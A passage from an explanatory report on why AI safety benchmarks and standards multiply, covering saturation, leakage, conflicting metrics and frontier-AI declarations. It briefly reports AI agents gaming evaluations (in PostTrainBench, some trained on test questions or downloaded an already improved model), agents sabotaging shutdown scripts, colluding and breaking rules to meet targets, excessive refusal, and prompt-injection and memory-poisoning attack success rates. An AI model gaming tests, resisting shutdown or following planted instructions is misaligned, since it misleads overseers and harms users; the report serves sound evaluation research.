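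*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with five people who build benchmarks, held between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, on subjects that included mental health, bias and toxic language. They hoped that safety benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help to hold developers to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used their published benchmarks. One had shared a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said "we weren't really sure if it was being used".

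None of the five used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on internal tests built from red-teaming, records of what users had typed, and user feedback. One described these as an ecosystem that constantly "adapts", unlike the fixed benchmarks published in journals.

Five people, most of them from the researchers' own professional networks, cannot represent the whole field. None named agents or weapons as their main subject, and companies may test for those differently. But the interviews suggest an explanation for the gaps in Stanford HAI's table. A new public benchmark may compete less with older public ones than with a company's private tests, which fit the company's products better and which outsiders can't check.

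### Saturation and leakage

One reason people build new benchmarks is that the old ones stop telling the best models apart. This is called saturation. To measure it, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance might produce. If those two models score *s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions, on *n* questions, the expected noise is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

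and the saturation index is

exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²).

An index near 1 means the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, and 0.7 or above counts as high. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. All 29 still had leaderboards in use, so some people evidently keep running a test after it is saturated.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on a choice in the formula. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 92%. The noise is then about 0.078 and the saturation index is 0.86, which is high. The usual statistical formula divides by *n* instead of √*n*. That would reduce the noise to about 0.017 and the index to 0.05, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks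 stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band of the five-band scale. The claim that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore safer than the claim that half of them are saturated.

About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks that kept their test questions secret were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 kept them secret. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation treats tests with more questions as less noisy.

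InjecAgent shows how quickly a safety benchmark can saturate. In 2024 it reported that GPT-4 fell for 24% of its attacks, and for 47% of a strengthened set. By 2026 most models scored so close to zero on the ordinary attacks that Miles Li and colleagues used the strengthened ones instead. Even then, ten of the twelve models resisted every attack in a sample of 50. Those ten were still vulnerable to prompt injection, as each fell for at least half of the attacks in AgentDojo.

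A saturated safety test can still be worth running after a harder one appears. Against Llama 4 Maverick, 42% of the same InjecAgent attacks succeeded, which anyone considering it as an agent would want to know. For capabilities, people mostly want to know which model is best, but for safety it can be just as important to find the one that fails a test the others pass. An index based on the five best models cannot show whether a test is still useful for this.

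A different problem is that a benchmark's questions, once public, can leak into the data that companies use to train models. A model may then learn to refuse those particular requests, which raises its score, without becoming any safer on similar ones. One of the five benchmark developers told Megan Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only while "you have not shared that prompt with anyone". He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes and treats building benchmarks as recurring work. Leakage is a serious problem for most safety benchmarks, because 186 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed use a fixed set of data.

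### New risks and old disagreements

Other new benchmarks exist because AI systems can do new things, and little in them duplicates older tests of toxic language. A test that covers only a chatbot's replies cannot show whether an agent would delete the wrong files or sabotage the script meant to shut it down. Miles Li and colleagues found six benchmarks mainly about autonomy and human control, all from 2025 or 2026. Nine more deal with groups of agents, which may collude or leak private information to one another.

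Gaps remain. None of the 40 agent benchmarks is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, and 165 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue are only in English. Miles Li and colleagues recommend both new benchmarks for robustness and a common set of eight to ten benchmarks instead of continued proliferation. The two recommendations are compatible if the new benchmarks fill gaps, but anyone who writes a benchmark can claim that it fills one.

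People also disagree about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where the same words can be abusive or harmless depending on who says them and to whom. Only 79 of their 210 benchmarks base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social norm. Megan Li and colleagues interviewed one developer who needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get mental health experts to agree on which answers were harmful. Another developer thought such disagreement was worth measuring, because ideas of what a stereotype is vary around the world.

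Better definitions might eventually lead to one benchmark if disagreement is a mistake to correct. But if it reflects real differences in values, a single benchmark would have to favor some values over others, much as a single coffee label would have had to serve some farmers better than others.

### Credit for publishing, none for retiring

Academic rewards probably increase the number of safety benchmarks, although no study has measured by how much. Chu and colleagues compared the 31 benchmark papers they studied with 382 other papers on the same subjects. The benchmark papers received about as many citations, and their code received more stars on GitHub. Writing a benchmark is therefore at least as good a way to get noticed as doing other research in the field.

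Keeping a benchmark up to date seems to bring little reward. Citations correlated at about 0.7 with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author. Benchmarks with working code were cited more than those with no code, but well-written code made no significant difference. These are correlations among a small number of papers, and well-known authors may produce better benchmarks. But the pattern resembles that of standards consortia, which receive members and fees before anyone uses the standard.

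Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to maintain his but lost the incentive when he could not tell whether anyone had adopted it. Authors who don't know who uses their benchmark also have no good way to tell when it has stopped being useful.

The field also has no custom of retiring benchmarks. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) found little guidance on when or how to do it, and proposed criteria for withdrawing a benchmark fully or in part. They warn that scores on an outdated benchmark can overstate a model's capabilities or hide them. Megan Li and colleagues compare benchmarks with software, where developers number their versions and warn users when an old one is about to lose support. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators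 decide in advance what should happen once the best models' scores become indistinguishable.

Even with such rules, retirement would be hard to enforce. The merged Rainforest Alliance could close UTZ's old programme, but a benchmark's developers can only take down its leaderboard and tell people to stop using it. Anyone who has downloaded the questions can keep running them, and some would have good reason to, since a familiar test lets them compare new models with old ones.

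### Why nothing forces a choice

None of these studies tests why old and new benchmarks survive together, but the theory of adoption suggests an explanation. Running one more benchmark usually takes little time and effort. A researcher who needs two hours to set up a test, and then runs 50 cases on each model over the internet, does not have to give up any other test to do it. Being able to use several benchmarks at once, known as multi-homing, removes most of the pressure to agree on one. Unlike modem owners, who had to match their internet provider, two laboratories that prefer different benchmarks can each run both.

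Benchmarks still have some network effect, because a score is more useful when other models have scores on the same test. That may be why developers so often report the same capability benchmarks. A good result on SWE-bench Verified helps sell a model, and buyers expect to see one. A company may gain less from publishing a comparable safety score, particularly if the score might be bad. If so, the network effect is weaker for safety benchmarks, where convergence would help outsiders most. This too is a guess, because Stanford HAI's table doesn't show companies' motives.

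Adding a test may not stay easy. ToolEmu, an early benchmark for agents, uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent would use. Miles Li and colleagues report that this takes about 15 minutes, while a real test environment takes about eight hours. Only five of the 40 agent benchmarks run in the most realistic settings, on live websites or with real tools in an isolated system. If such tests become the norm, researchers may have to choose between benchmarks they can now run together.

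Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that between 2015 and 2020, machine learning researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. Later evidence shows more variety. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Yet developers still share a small core of capability tests, and Solanke considers only seven safety benchmarks popular. The number of benchmarks can therefore grow quickly while most attention stays on a few, which may be old.

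## What is lost and gained by having many AI safety benchmarks?

The main drawback of having many AI safety benchmarks is that their results are hard to compare. Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, and researchers use the same name for scores that measure different things. The main benefits are that many benchmarks can cover more risks than one, and that researchers can check one test against another. Some disagreement between tests of different risks is expected, since a model may be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page. Disagreement between tests of the same risk is more worrying, and two studies from 2026 looked for it.

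### One name for several quantities

For the benchmarks in the catalogue, Solanke also recorded how they calculate their scores. Familiar labels turned out to have several meanings:

| Label | Some of its meanings |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Withholding forbidden information (NESSiE); safety for a particular user (CASTLE); safety in medicine (MedSafetyBench) |
| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests (SafetyPrompts); refusing harmless ones (OR-Bench); declining to answer when unsure (T3) |
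| Attack success rate | The share of jailbreaks that work; the same after merging attacks that use one strategy; success graded by severity |

A high refusal rate is therefore good on SafetyPrompts and bad on OR-Bench. Conversely, NESSiE reports scores for safety, helpfulness and both together from the same paired questions, and a reader could mistake the three scores for independent evidence. Solanke gives examples of shared labels but hasn't counted how common they are.

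Attack success rates can differ widely depending on how they are measured. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new attack on a model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on 31%. The established attack was scored on a single answer to each request, while the new one was scored on whichever of 392 answers was most likely to count as a success.

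If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, one try succeeds 1% of the time, but 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. Reports of 1% and 98% could therefore describe the same model, attack and request.

Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack. They asked each one 50 times, at a setting that made the answers more random, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The team that wrote the requests had reported 31% for the same model, with one answer per request and a different grader. The two figures aren't comparable, but either might be useful. The result from repeated tries is relevant to someone worried about a persistent attacker, while the single-answer result is more relevant to someone worried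 about ordinary conversations.

Even with the same counting rule, a grader may make different mistakes on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the grader reports will on average be

(share of successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it miscounts) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each comply with half of all harmful requests. A grader correctly identifies 76% of the first model's compliant answers but also counts 16% of its other answers as compliant, so the measured compliance rate is 46%. For the second model, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The first model looks clearly safer, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

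### Four benchmarks and eleven models

Miles Li and colleagues ranked their twelve models on four benchmarks to find out whether the choice of benchmark changes which models look safest. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target.

They summarised the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* benchmarks rank *n* models. Add up each model's ranks to get a total *R*ᵢ, and call the average total *R̄*. Then

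*W* = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It is 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total, with good ranks on some benchmarks cancelling out bad ranks on others. Unrelated rankings give 1/*m* on average for *m* benchmarks, which is 0.25 for four.

Li and colleagues report a *W* of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), which means unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They conclude that the four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance.

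This figure rests on less information than "twelve models, four benchmarks" suggests. Llama 4 Maverick couldn't finish AgentHarm because of limits on access to the model, so the calculation covers eleven models. Ten of those tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark contributed almost nothing. On AgentHarm, nine of the eleven scored between 0.04 and 0.16 on 50 tasks, and their margins of error all overlap, so their order is partly luck. Calculating *W* from the published scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, which is slightly higher than the paper's figure but still below 0.25.

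The AgentDojo scores are a bigger problem. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are listed with attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. But they calculated the attack success rate as one minus a score called "security". If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking, and the models listed at 100% actually resisted every attack. Li and colleagues also point out that the models came in a similar order in four of AgentDojo's five settings, but reversed scores would be just as consistent.

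Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise *W* to 0.56 (corrected for ties) and lower *p* to about 0.01, which would mean the benchmarks agree fairly well. The published scores don't show which direction is correct, so the *W* of 0.10 is weak evidence of disagreement.

The test also has limited power. With eleven models and four benchmarks, *W* has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks, by the formula (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1). (A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) If the true average were 0.28, a study this size would fail to find a significant result roughly half the time.

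Even a large study with the same result would not show that anything was wrong with the benchmarks, because the four cover three different risks: misuse, prompt injection and breaking rules to reach a goal. Grok 4.20 was the worst of the eleven models at both refusing misuse and keeping to the rules, but a model that does badly on one risk won't necessarily do badly on the others. When a model's results differ between risks, a single safety ranking would leave out information that a buyer needs.

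### Tests of the same risk

It is fairer to compare benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which models often failed to answer in the required format, and calculated rank correlations between the rest.

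The average correlation between benchmarks in the same group was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Among the benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for recognising unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The gap between safety and capabilities was 0.38 among models released from October 2024 onwards and 0.21 among earlier ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

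Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. Their groups of benchmarks are broad, and "refusal" or "bias" may cover several things that vary separately. For example, the group for unsafe behaviour includes a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons and a test of whether a model tells users what they want to hear. There is little reason to expect scores on those two tests to agree.

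But a benchmark's design also affects its results. Several of the bias benchmarks score race and gender separately. If these scores measured distinct kinds of bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree best with each other. Instead, the gender and race scores from a single benchmark agreed much more closely, by 0.72 on average. A model's rank depended more on which benchmark was used than on which kind of bias was scored.

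Desai and colleagues also found that answer format and scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did. This finding is less convincing because the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the grader from that of the subject. It compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and a language model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, offers some support for the finding, since its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

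Narrower tests may agree better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with another test of harmful compliance, which measures whether models comply with forbidden requests that use a jailbreak. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for their scores on two knowledge tests. When the paper accounted for the similarity of models from the same developer, the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be slight or almost perfect.

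Their results also show that small samples can mislead. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read records of what agents did and decide whether each was unsafe. Among seven models, those that were safest on AgentHarm seemed worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The four-benchmark test used eleven models, not many more than seven, so its results may be unreliable for the same reason.

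### Where a disagreement comes from

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, which can differ a lot between rating agencies. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

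- Scope: one agency rates something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: two agencies rate the same thing using different indicators.
- Weight: the agencies disagree about how much each category should count.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if the agencies had agreed on what to rate and how much each thing mattered.

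The same method would work on AI models. Suppose two benchmark suites test the same model, with scores out of 100. Suite A gives its two risks equal weight. Suite B gives half the weight to privacy and a quarter to each of its two other risks.

| | Misuse | Prompt injection | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 90 | 70 | Not tested | 80 |
| Suite B | 80 | 40 | 30 | 45 |

Replacing suite A's scores for misuse and prompt injection with suite B's lowers the overall score from 80 to 60, so measurement accounts for 20 points of the gap. Adding privacy, with all three risks weighted equally, lowers it to 50, so scope accounts for another 10. Applying suite B's own weights lowers it to 45, so weighting accounts for the last 5. Taking the steps in another order would change the split somewhat. Berg and his co-authors used a statistical method across hundreds of companies instead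 of comparing one case at a time.

To do this for AI safety, researchers would need a shared list of risks, at least two tests of each main risk, and results for the same models on a common scale. They would also need suites that combine results into one overall score, since a benchmark for a single risk has no weights to compare. The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues used aren't enough, because only prompt injection has two tests, and nearly all the models tied on one of them. Desai and colleagues' public dataset is a better starting point, but someone would first have to divide its groups into narrower ones.

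Finding out why benchmark results differ would be worthwhile because the remedy depends on the cause. If suites cover different risks or weight them differently, their creators can publish a separate result for each risk so that readers can choose what matters to them. If two tests of the same risk give conflicting results, at least one of them may be wrong, and publishing more detail won't reveal which.

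### Choosing which results to publish

When benchmarks disagree, a developer can choose the ones that make its model look good. Suppose a model's ranks on four benchmarks are unrelated. The chance that it misses the top quarter on all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so it has a 68% chance of a top-quarter place on at least one. With ten benchmarks, that chance rises to 94%. If all the benchmarks ranked models in the same order, the chance would be 25% regardless of the number of benchmarks.

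Wang and colleagues' scores for 18 models show that this is realistic. Eleven of the 18 were among the top four on at least one of three measures: resisting prompt injection on InjecAgent, avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, and recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but the worst R-Judge score, because it judged only 4% of the harmless records to be harmless. AgentHarm gives credit to an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails, so a weak model can do well there without being especially cautious.

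There is much less evidence that developers select results in this way. Stanford HAI found that they publish few comparable safety scores of any kind. Desai and colleagues checked which of their 56 benchmarks developers had reported for eleven models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Only four models had a result on any of the safety benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each had a result on BBQ, the test of social bias, and Grok 4.1 had results on a test of flattery and a test of hazardous knowledge.

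Developers do not all report the same benchmarks. A company might choose one because it is well known, suits the product, or gives a good score, and readers can't tell which from a list of published results. The list also omits results on benchmarks outside the sample. To show that developers select favourable results, someone would have to run the unreported benchmarks on the same models and find worse scores.

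### Why agreement might not help

If every developer reported the same benchmark, this kind of selection would be impossible. Whether anyone would learn more about safety would depend on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, covering capabilities as well as safety. About half tested an abstract quality, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half came with reasons to think they measured what they were meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Yu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in safety benchmarks, which often rely on a series of proxies for real harm and assume that each proxy tracks the next.

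If the whole industry settled on BBQ accuracy as its measure of bias, a smarter model might look less biased just because it was smarter. One BBQ question is roughly "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. For each of the three models whose developers reported BBQ results, BBQ was either the only bias measure or one of two.

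The main score on R-Judge has a different flaw. This score, called F1, combines two quantities: the share of unsafe records that a model catches, and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

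Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than a program that flags everything would, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A company that chose its safety monitor by this score could do worse than if it chose that program. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

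Sometimes a benchmark's questions are flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests in their experiment and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would clearly be acceptable in two, and was borderline in seven. A model that sensibly answered such requests would look unsafe to everyone who used the same list.

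Having several benchmarks makes these faults easier to find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs that a set of benchmarks measures a real ability. Benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and their scores should be distinguishable from those for other abilities (discriminant validity). Researchers can't check for agreement when only one test exists. Desai and colleagues found the problem with BBQ by comparing it with other bias benchmarks and with reasoning benchmarks. Some duplication is therefore useful, even when two tests have the same purpose.

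Agreement between tests isn't sufficient either. *Measuring what Matters* also lists content validity, which requires a test to represent all the important aspects of what it measures. Two tests of political bias could agree perfectly even if both covered only the United States.

### Are the costs worth paying?

Fransen lists five possible harms of competing sustainability standards: confusion, contradictory requirements, expense for producers, a burden on funders, and a race to the bottom. Fransen doesn't estimate the size of these harms, and some apply to AI safety benchmarks better than others.

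Of the problems that come with having many standards, confusion applies most directly to AI safety benchmarks. A shopper who can't tell coffee labels apart may stop trusting all of them, and a buyer who finds "safety score" used with three meanings might stop trusting safety scores.

Contradictions between benchmarks are a smaller problem, since no one has to meet a benchmark until a customer or regulator insists on a result. Their goals can still conflict. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound harmful, so a developer under pressure to improve on one kind of test may do worse on the other. This is a good reason to keep both, because a model could get a perfect score on refusing harmful requests by refusing everything.

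Simple tests take a modest amount of computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip for their 53 models and 56 benchmarks. But they excluded benchmarks that needed human graders or longer conversations, and realistic tests of agents take much more time. Funders may also pay several teams to build nearly the same test, though none of these studies measures how much money that wastes.

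With benchmarks, a race to the bottom would come from developers favouring the easy tests that already exist. Benchmark creators have less reason than the owners of coffee labels to make their tests easier, because they seldom need companies to sign up.

The most obvious benefit of having many benchmarks is wider coverage, but they cover less than their number suggests. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measure only safety, so they can't distinguish a careful agent from a useless one. The six devoted to agents' memory are all about attackers who plant false material in it. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space, which Li and colleagues say has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use. A benchmark for this failure would add more coverage than another one on planted memories.

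Researchers also learn from the differences between benchmarks. They created tests of over-refusal because tests of refusal couldn't detect excessive caution. WASP, the prompt injection test for agents that browse the web, records partly successful attacks as well as completed ones. Attackers got partway in up to 86% of cases, and WASP describes the agents' protection as largely "security by incompetence", because the agents often started to follow the attacker's instructions but were not capable enough to finish. An earlier kind of test that counted only completed attacks would have rated these agents as safe, even though a more capable agent with the same weakness would be dangerous.

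Finally, variety makes it harder to do well by training for one test. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, in which AI agents have to improve another model within a limited computing budget. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, and some downloaded a model that someone else had already improved. A much lower score on a second benchmark that tests the same ability with different questions would be a warning sign that a model had been trained on the first benchmark's questions. This protection depends on how different the tests are. Five benchmarks that all use the same grader may protect less than two with different graders, because a model trained to score well with that grader could do well on all five.

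## Are AI standards and companies' safety frameworks multiplying too?

AI standards and companies' safety frameworks are multiplying too, but few are meant to replace earlier ones. Governments and AI companies keep signing declarations, and the newer ones tend to cite the older ones with approval. Standards committees mostly divide the work, but several have written about managing AI risks, and the European Union wants its own version. The largest developers each have a safety framework. The frameworks have similar outlines but differ on which dangers they cover and what a company must do when a model becomes dangerous.

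### Declarations about safe AI

The early declarations were lists of ethical principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 of them for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), and 88% had come out after 2016. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Like the clothing codes, the guidelines had converged on a vocabulary, but they differed on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

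Since 2023, governments have concentrated on what the developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should do about severe risks.

| Text | Agreed by | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Test models, report their abilities and limits, share information about incidents |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Be more open about frontier models (no specific duties) |
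| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and stop if they can't stay below them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, build ways to shut models down |

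The Seoul commitments are the strictest of these. A company that signed them promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised only to have ways of restricting, pausing or shutting down their models. The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does not set out when they should do so. As Stanciuc points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), it also contains no shared limits on risk.

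Governments and companies had planned to define such limits at the Paris summit of February 2025, according to TVC News. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the emphasis had by then moved from safety to "action", which in practice meant adopting AI. The summit's statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Britain declined to sign because it thought the statement had too little substance. In November 2026, the signatories of the Paris Call promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. New declarations keep appearing partly because governments and companies have not finished what they set out to do in earlier ones.

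The promised framework could become one more competing standard, like the fifteenth in the comic, because its sponsors want to unify the field. So far it is only planned, and it is meant to build on existing frameworks, including those from Hiroshima and Seoul. Signatories of the Paris Call did not have to leave any older agreement.

Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc lists six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI. Only the Dutch list includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists these three as participants in the meeting but not as signatories, so the Dutch list may have mixed participants with signatories. The three may also have signed later, because the declaration was still open.

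The White House accord is a more likely competitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Six weeks later, the Paris Call's signatories took on a similar task. By Stanciuc's list, 14 companies signed at least one of the two texts, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord.

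A company can honour both the accord and the Paris Call with much the same work, since a good outside evaluator would help to satisfy either. The accord is mainly about who inside and outside a company checks its controls, while the Paris Call is more about making test results comparable between countries. If the two groups write different testing rules, companies that signed both would face conflicting requirements. Neither text is legally binding, although the accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

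### Who writes formal AI standards

Standards bodies work more slowly and in much more detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint subcommittee on AI since 2017. The ITU, which settled the modem war, also writes AI standards. IEEE, an association of engineers, has several, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems. CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, write Europe's AI standards. In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

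In March 2026 a NIST-funded programme called ASCET published a survey of AI standards. It drew on public databases of standards, strategy documents, and the views of people in government, industry and universities, according to ASTM International (2026), which runs the programme. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) reports that the survey found standards lacking, insufficient or fragmented on several subjects, including bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interpret and respond to AI output. The total number of AI standards is therefore a poor guide to how well they cover the field, which can have several overlapping documents on managing risk and still have too few on where training data comes from.

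People disagree about how many standards there are even for a single law, the EU's AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, built a website to track them. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he complains that some sources wrongly put the number as high as 40.

### One risk under three standards

These bodies overlap most clearly in risk management. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that develop or use AI, and NIST published its framework. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a European standard for the risk management that the AI Act requires. A company following any of the three would list what could go wrong, judge how serious it is, address it, and check again later.

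| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework | European draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | How an organisation manages AI | Any AI system, if the organisation chooses | Each high-risk AI system |
| Who sets the limit on acceptable risk | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, within limits set by law |
| What following it earns | A certificate from an auditor | Nothing formal | Easier proof of obeying the AI Act, once approved |

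Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and discovers that it marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers returning to work. As a result, 2,000 applicants a year lose interviews. Fixing the fault would cost €60,000. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will sue and win €400,000, so not fixing it has an expected cost of €20,000.

ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which usually means the organisation's own. If the company looked only at its own losses, it would save €40,000 on average by doing nothing. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it requires companies to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The company must therefore consider harm to the 2,000 applicants even if none of them sues.

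The difference in practice is smaller than these definitions suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, and NIST's framework covers harm to people as well as to organisations. A conscientious company would fix the fault under any of the three. But ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a less conscientious one could follow either and leave the fault in place. A crosswalk could match the steps in these documents fairly well without showing that two of them allow this.

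### Why the EU needed its own standards

European standards bodies often adopt international standards unchanged, as CEN and CENELEC did for AI terminology. They could not do the same for most of the AI Act's requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but the Act requires the company to show that each high-risk product meets the law.

The AI Act also gives European standards a legal role that ISO and NIST cannot provide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal requirements unless they find evidence against it. A company can prove compliance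 in another way, but it has to make the whole case itself. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission may also write its own specifications, which would add another kind of document.

The European drafts are meant to complement one another. They cover separate subjects, such as risk management, quality management, data, bias and cybersecurity. The committee is also preparing a guide to how its standards relate to one another and to the AI Act. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

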